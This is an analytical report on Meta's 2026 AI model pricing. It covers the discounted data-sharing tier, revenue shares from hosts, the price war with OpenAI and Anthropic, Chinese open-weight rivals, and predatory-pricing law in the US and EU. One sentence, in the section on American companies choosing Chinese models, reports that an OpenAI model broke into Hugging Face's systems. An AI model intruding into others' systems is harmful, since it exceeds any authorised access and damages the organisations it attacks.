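Meta discounts the contributor tier in exchange for data it can use to improve its models. Zuckerberg described the general idea in July as a "flywheel", in which people use a product, the company learns from their behaviour, and the better product attracts more people. From a coding agent, Meta could learn which changes passed a program's tests and which ones the programmer had to undo.

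Meta gets no such data from privately run models or from the standard tier. Among its products for developers, it therefore gets this data mainly from contributor customers, and much of their traffic on OpenRouter comes from an app for chatting with fictional characters.

The consumer agent could be a better source because people use it to shop, travel and organise their lives, which are the tasks Meta wants it to learn. But Meta has limited this source too. In October, Zuckerberg promised a confidential version of the agent whose contents even Meta couldn't read, and the Meta AI chatbot already has a private mode. Someone planning medical appointments has good reason to choose these options, so the data Meta collects may underrepresent some of the most difficult and valuable tasks.

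### Recruitment and political standing

Researchers often want other people to see and use their work, so a company that publishes its models may attract better staff or pay them less. On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg named recruitment as one of the benefits of open releases.

If openness helped Meta recruit, the advantage was small. After more than two years of releasing Llama models, Meta still had to offer some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and the first model released by the laboratory they joined was closed. Li said in July 2026 that employee pay had risen mainly because of technical hires, particularly in AI, even though Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs. Recruiting might have been harder without Llama, but it was already very expensive for shareholders.

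Openness may also help Meta politically. A company that publishes weights can present itself as a check on powerful rivals and ask lawmakers not to write rules that only closed developers could meet. Zuckerberg has made this case repeatedly. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reports that, the day before the July call, he attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for hoarding information. On the call, he said Meta was the only major company whose main goal was "putting superintelligence directly into people's hands". He returned to the theme in his August essay.

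It is hard to find evidence that open models have improved Meta's position in debates about AI. In August, Meta agreed to the states' settlement, which could cost $18 billion. In October, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to Gerut, and Meta plans to appeal. Both cases concern its social networks, so they are a poor test of whether open models have helped. But they show that goodwill towards Muse would have to outweigh serious distrust of the company.

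Meta also weakens its argument by keeping its strongest models closed. Meta sets the terms for using Muse Wonder, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their models. The consumer agent gives many people access to a powerful model, but Meta still decides what it can do and what it costs.

### Later sales of stronger models

A developer who starts with a free or cheap Muse model may later buy a more expensive one. They could test an idea with Muse Glimmer on a laptop, build a prototype on the contributor tier, and move to the standard tier when the product has customers with private data. They could then use Muse Wonder for difficult tasks, since changing models within the API is easy.

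By the previous section's estimates, Meta loses $0.03 to $0.19 per million tokens on an agent in the contributor tier and earns $0.23 to $0.39 in the standard tier. To break even, Meta would need 7 percent of customers to move to the standard tier if serving costs are low, and 45 percent if they are high. This assumes that every customer uses the same number of tokens, and that those who move stay on the standard tier for as long as the rest stay on the contributor tier. Counting the value of the data that contributor customers supply would lower both percentages.

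Meta has not published upgrade rates. Easy switching also helps its competitors, because a developer on a routing platform can replace Muse Spark with a rival's model almost as easily as with Muse Wonder. Meta's stronger models will therefore have to be good enough to win API customers. Muse Code may keep customers longer, since Meta trained the model and the tool together and sells Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers.

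If enough customers did upgrade, Meta wouldn't need advertising to justify the contributor tier's price. Advertising would only provide the cash until then, as investors do for a start-up that loses money on its first customers.

### A share of hosts' revenue

Meta can also earn money from its open models when other companies sell access to them. In July 2023, soon after Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg told analysts that large cloud companies reselling the model should give Meta part of the revenue. He said he didn't expect this to be a large amount in the near term.

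Court filings that became public in 2025 confirmed that Meta had made such deals and received a percentage of some hosts' revenue from Llama. The filings came from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case in which a group of authors sued the company for using pirated copies of their books to train Llama. Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that selling access wasn't Meta's business model. He was right about direct sales, but Meta had already arranged to profit when others sold access.

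The filings also contained a 2024 forecast in which Meta expected its generative AI products to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2035. The second range is presumably a total for the whole period, since even its lower end is well above Meta's present yearly revenue. Although the authors' lawyers had an interest in showing that a free model was a commercial product, the figures came from Meta.

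Direct sales almost certainly missed the forecast for 2025. All of Meta's other app revenue came to only about $1.3 billion in the second and third quarters combined, and much of that was from paid messaging. Meta could have reached $2 billion only by counting additional advertising revenue that it credited to AI. If the forecast included such revenue, Meta already expected a large part of its return to come from advertising.

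A share of hosts' revenue is unlikely to change this in the near future. If hosts sold five trillion tokens of Muse Spark Open a week at $0.44 per million, their revenue would be about $114 million a year. A hypothetical 20 percent share would give Meta about $23 million of that. Contracts with large companies, which OpenRouter's figures don't include, could add to Meta's revenue.

Collecting this money also conflicts with making the model a cheap complement. A host that pays Meta a percentage has to charge more or accept a smaller profit, while a host that sells DeepSeek's open models under a standard licence pays DeepSeek nothing. Meta released Muse Glimmer under an Apache licence, and it would have done the same with Muse Spark Open if its main aim were to make models as cheap and common as possible. The stricter licence suggests that Meta wants its larger open model to be widely used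 but also wants to be paid for it.

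## Effects on competitors and on market prices

Prices for language models fell steeply in the second half of 2026, but Meta probably didn't cause most of the decline. OpenAI was considering large cuts before Meta opened its API, and the cheap models that worried American developers were mostly Chinese. By October Meta was matching its rivals' prices.

### The price cuts of 2026

The table lists the main changes in API prices. Most entries come from the chronology in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and from Willison's (2026) price notes.

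| Date | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 at launch, due to rise to $3 / $15 |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 at launch |
| 9 July | Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 / $4.25 at launch |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | From $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra | From $2.50 / $15 to $2 / $12 |
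| Early August | Meta Muse Spark 1.2, contributor tier | $0.10 / $0.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | Launch price made permanent |
| 21 August | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | From $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | Cached input from $1 to $0.25 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
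| 22 September | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20, against $5 / $25 for Opus 5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | Cached input from $0.20 to $0.10 |
| By late October | Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50, against $1 / $5 for Haiku 4.5 |
| 9 November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40, against $10 / $50 for Fable 5.1 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40, against $10 / $50 for GPT-6 Astra |

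Google joined in too. 央视财经's *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026) reports that it launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-August at half its predecessor's price.

Anthropic's cut to the price of cached input matters because agents resend so much text. Woolf estimates that it made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use, but a saving that large would require almost all of a customer's spending to be on cached tokens. If 97 percent of an agent's tokens are cached, 2 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, the saving is 44 percent. It is only 16 percent for the agent in earlier examples, which takes in 30 tokens for each one it writes and has 85 percent of its input cached.

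The next table shows what that agent pays, leaving out the extra fee some sellers charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model line | Early summer 2026 | Latest price listed above | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $0.42 | $0.04 | −91% |
| OpenAI Sol | $2.10 | $0.70 | −67% |
| Anthropic Opus | $1.94 | $1.39 | −28% |
| Anthropic Fable | $3.89 | $2.62 | −33% |
| Meta Muse Spark, standard tier | $0.44 | $0.44 | None |

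*US dollars per million tokens, for an agent. The Sol figure is for GPT-6.1.*

Luna cost this agent about as much as Muse Spark when Meta entered the market, and a tenth as much by late September.

Market-wide averages also fell. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that Silicon Data's index of spending per million tokens fell to $0.97 on 1 September, less than half its summer peak. Woolf reports that the average cost of a token on Vercel's platform had dropped to 43 percent of its April level by October, though total spending rose. Such averages also fall when customers move to cheaper models, so they overstate how far sellers cut their prices.

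### Whether Meta caused the cuts

Some of the low prices came too early to be a response to Meta. Reuters' *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report on 10 June that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win Anthropic's customers. Meta's API opened a month later, one day after Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI promoted Grok as a bargain, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but Meta then charged 38 percent less for input and 29 percent less for output.

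The best evidence that Meta influenced competitors' prices is that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent three weeks after Meta's launch. Luna was the OpenAI model that had tied with Muse Spark 1.1 in independent tests. But Luna already cost less per task than Muse Spark, so OpenAI didn't need nearly so large a cut to compete with Meta.

OpenAI did need a price cut to compete with DeepSeek. It published a chart of quality against cost per task with the announcement, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart at the old price. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026) lists the Chinese model GLM-5.2 among those on the chart. The Decoder drew the same conclusion in its headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*.

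OpenAI gave a different reason, that its models had become cheaper to run. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits OpenAI's own model with rewriting code that cut serving costs by 20 percent, and with experiments that made generating tokens over 15 percent more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna, its cost would have fallen by about 30 percent. An 80 percent price cut could then be profitable only if OpenAI's margin on Luna had been at least 71 percent beforehand. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify. If it didn't, it either gave up a large margin or began selling Luna at a loss, and lower costs wouldn't explain either decision.

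Anthropic's price cut on cached tokens doesn't look like a reply to Meta either. Meta's standard tier charges 12 percent of the normal input price for cached input, a slightly smaller discount than OpenAI already offered. Anthropic went down to 2.5 percent with Fable 5.1, close to the 2 percent DeepSeek had charged since April. Meta's contributor tier also charges 2 percent, but customers with confidential code can't use it.

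OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly reacting to each other. They released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, and in October OpenAI copied within weeks Anthropic's offer of free API credits for subscribers. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describing a price war between the two companies. Their customers were also pressing for lower bills. Willison recounts, for example, that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per coding tool.

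OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore probably have made most of these price cuts without Meta. Meta may have led OpenAI to cut Luna's price further or sooner, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it did.

Rivals seem to have influenced Meta's prices at least as much as Meta influenced theirs. When Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October, it charged the same prices for input, cached input and output as Anthropic had charged for Opus 5.5 since September. In November it gave Muse Ember the same basic price as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 but scheduled a rise on 1 December to $4 and $20, the same price as Muse Wonder.

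### The open models Meta competes with

Chinese companies lead in open weights. The main ones are Moonshot AI with Kimi, Zhipu AI with GLM, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open, and Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output. In October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison notes that no open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones before, and that only Opus 5.5 scored higher in Artificial Analysis's tests.

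DeepSeek competes more on price. V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens when it came out in April, so the agent's tokens would cost about $0.03 per million, a fourteenth of Muse Spark's standard price.

Other Western developers also released strong open models in late 2026. Lambert credits Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam with roughly halving the gap between American and Chinese open models. The French company Mistral followed in late October with the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from the newsletter The Rundown AI, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

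Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its full set of tests on each model, which reflects how many tokens the model uses. Willison reproduced these figures in October.

| Model | Weights | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Open | $1,607 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | $2,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at its launch price | Closed | $2,407 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $2,503 |
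| Kimi K3 | Open | $3,658 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $5,324 |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | $5,733 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $13,129 |

Muse Spark is cheaper to use than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so Chinese models do not undercut every competitor. Muse Spark Open still faces difficult competition, because both of those models are better, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about as good and comes from a much cheaper line. Muse Wonder cost more to test than GPT-6 Astra, although its tokens were 60 percent cheaper.

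### American companies that chose Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

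Meta's supporters used to name DoorDash as a Llama customer, and it may still run Llama somewhere. But when DoorDash wanted a newer open model, Meta had little to offer, because it released no open-weight language model between April 2025 and August 2026. According to The Decoder, Coinbase and the software company Lindy had already cut their AI spending considerably by July by switching to Chinese models. These companies wanted what Meta had offered with Llama, a capable model they could adapt and run cheaply.

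Open models also attract users for reasons other than price. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself after an OpenAI model broke into its systems, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Muse Spark Open might not have been a good substitute, because Meta gave it extra safety training against misuse.

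The House chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If removal does take that long, Meta can't quickly win these customers back just by matching the quality of those models. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

The restrictions in Muse Spark Open's licence would limit how much such a ban helped Meta. A power company that had to remove a Chinese model from its grid software and wanted an open model from Meta could replace it only with the much smaller Muse Glimmer. The chairs also have a political interest in presenting Chinese models as a threat. A few well-known adopters don't show how much of the market Meta lost.

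### The squeeze on companies that live on model sales

The Decoder argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure from two kinds of competitor. Meta and Google can sell models without needing to profit from them soon, and Chinese developers sell models at very low prices or give them away. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on high margins to cover their spending and justify their valuations. Kharazian likewise told Nolan that the price war was reducing their ability to profit from AI, which he thinks optimistic investors have overlooked.

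One reply is that customers with the hardest tasks pay for quality. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, at ten times the cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo. Ergo fails 20 more tasks in every hundred, so Opus is the better buy if each failure costs the customer more than $4.50, or three minutes' work by a programmer who costs $90 an hour.

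A related reply is that a model some months behind the best competes for different tasks. The price cuts fit this fairly well. Luna became 91 percent cheaper for the agent in the table, and Opus and Fable about 30 percent cheaper. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends in *Claude Fable 5.2* for work that needs its "highest level of intelligence", still costs that agent almost six times as much as Muse Spark. Meta's Muse Wonder is closer to the best models in both ability and price.

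Neither reply fully protects the labs, because customers can divide a job between models. OpenAI itself suggests using Sol to plan a programming task and Luna to carry it out. At late-July prices, an agent that used Sol for everything cost $2.10 per million tokens. Sending a tenth of the tokens to Sol and the rest to Luna would reduce that to $0.29. OpenAI would then have to sell more than seven times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, even if the customer never tried a rival's model. If the customer gave the routine work to Muse Ember or DeepSeek instead of Luna, OpenAI would lose all the revenue from that work.

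The contributor tier threatens the labs' corporate business less than its price suggests. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says that large companies deliberately pay more for plans that protect their data, according to InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026). He also thinks the tier may lead companies to decide more carefully which data is really confidential, in which case some of their less sensitive work could move to it.

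### Hosts between Meta's licence and Meta's API

Hosts that sell Muse Spark Open compete with Meta, which licenses it to them. At launch they charged the same price as Meta's standard tier, which sells the newer and better Muse Spark 1.3. Customers willing to share their data can pay Meta about a twentieth of that price.

A host can still make money at the launch price. The agent brings in $0.44 per million tokens, and serving it costs an estimated $0.05 to $0.21. If the host paid Meta a hypothetical 20 percent of its revenue, it would keep between $0.14 and $0.30. At the contributor price of $0.02, a host would lose money, so hosts have to compete with that tier on privacy and customisation rather than on price.

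Moonshot puts hosts in a similar position. Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter in July, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence requires hosts to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. This requirement closely resembles Riley's account of the Muse licence, which makes it more plausible that Meta's threshold is also yearly and applies only to hosts.

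Hosts can drop Muse Spark Open and sell another model if Meta's terms become too harsh, which limits what Meta can demand of them. Because they also sell other models, Meta's prices threaten one of their products rather than their whole business.

### The American test for predatory pricing

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out or discipline competitors, then raising prices once they are weaker. It differs from a loss leader, which can pay off even if every competitor survives.

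The main American precedent is *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. A cigarette maker accused a larger one of selling generic cigarettes below cost to force it to raise its own prices. The court ruled that the accuser must prove two things:

1. The price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost.
2. The seller had a realistic chance of recouping its loss through later prices above the competitive level. In a monopolisation case, the law requires a "dangerous probability" of this.

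The court didn't decide which measure of cost to use, because both sides had accepted average variable cost. It found it implausible that the losses could be recouped and ruled against the plaintiff. It reasoned that customers generally gain if a company sells at a loss and can never raise prices afterwards.

Meta's standard tier would very probably pass the cost test, since its price is well above the estimated serving cost. The contributor tier's price is probably below variable cost, but Meta could argue that it also receives customers' data in return. InternetUA quotes Mario Zechner, the developer of the coding tool Pi, who attributes a large improvement in coding agents during 2025 to Anthropic's training on users' sessions. If a court accepted that such data has a market value, it might find no loss. The free downloads would hardly count as sales below cost, since they cost Meta almost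 nothing.

The consumer agent is the clearest case of a product sold below cost, but Zuckerberg's plan to make it profitable doesn't require any competitor to leave the market.

### Why Meta could hardly recoup a loss

An American case over the API would almost certainly fail on recoupment. If Meta lost $0.19 per million tokens, the high estimate for the contributor tier, it would later have to earn an extra $0.19 per million on the same number of tokens, plus interest. The agent's owner would then pay at least $0.63 instead of $0.44. The owner could switch to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer, none of which is likely to close because of competition from Meta, whose share of requests on OpenRouter is below 2 percent.

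Releasing weights has made it even harder for Meta to raise prices later. If it drove every rival API out of business and then tripled its price, hosts could go on selling Muse Spark Open at the old price, and large customers could run it themselves. Neither would need to spend years training a model first. Meta can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and Muse Glimmer's Apache licence is irrevocable.

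The free weights hold down prices only for models of similar quality, so Meta could still charge more for a much better closed model. Meta might also refuse to renew the agreements that large hosts need to sell Muse Spark Open. But it can't block sales of GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek this way, and their weights would also hold down Meta's prices.

### The European test

The leading European case is *AKZO v Commission* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemical company, had cut its prices for flour additives to hurt a small British competitor that was expanding into AKZO's more important plastics business. The European Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company's prices are presumed abusive if they are below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

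Later judgments established that European authorities don't have to prove that the company could recoup its losses, which makes the European test easier to meet than the American one. The contributor tier's price could fall below the lower threshold if a court ignored the value of the data. The standard tier's price might fall below average total cost if Meta had to assign a large part of its training bill to that tier, and Meta's intentions would then matter.

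However, the test applies only to dominant companies. The court in *AKZO* treated a market share of 50 percent as evidence of dominance, and Meta's share of the market for access to models is far below that. Its market power is in social networks and advertising. European law can sometimes apply to conduct in a neighbouring market, but only where the two markets are closely linked, and a programmer doesn't need Facebook to rent Muse Spark. The link is stronger for the consumer agent, which Meta offers inside WhatsApp.

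European and US law also differ on "margin squeeze", a claim that companies hosting Meta's models might bring. Since *TeliaSonera* in 2011, European law has recognised it as a separate abuse, in which a dominant supplier leaves too small a gap between the price it charges competitors for an essential input and the price it charges its own customers. The US Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *linkLine* in 2009, where the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal with its competitors and its retail price wasn't predatory. A host would struggle to win in Europe too, because it can sell other companies' open models.

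No competition authority appears to have opened a predatory-pricing case over Meta's models. The European Commission began an antitrust investigation into Meta's AI business in December 2025, but it concerned whether Meta's WhatsApp terms shut out competitors' chatbots.
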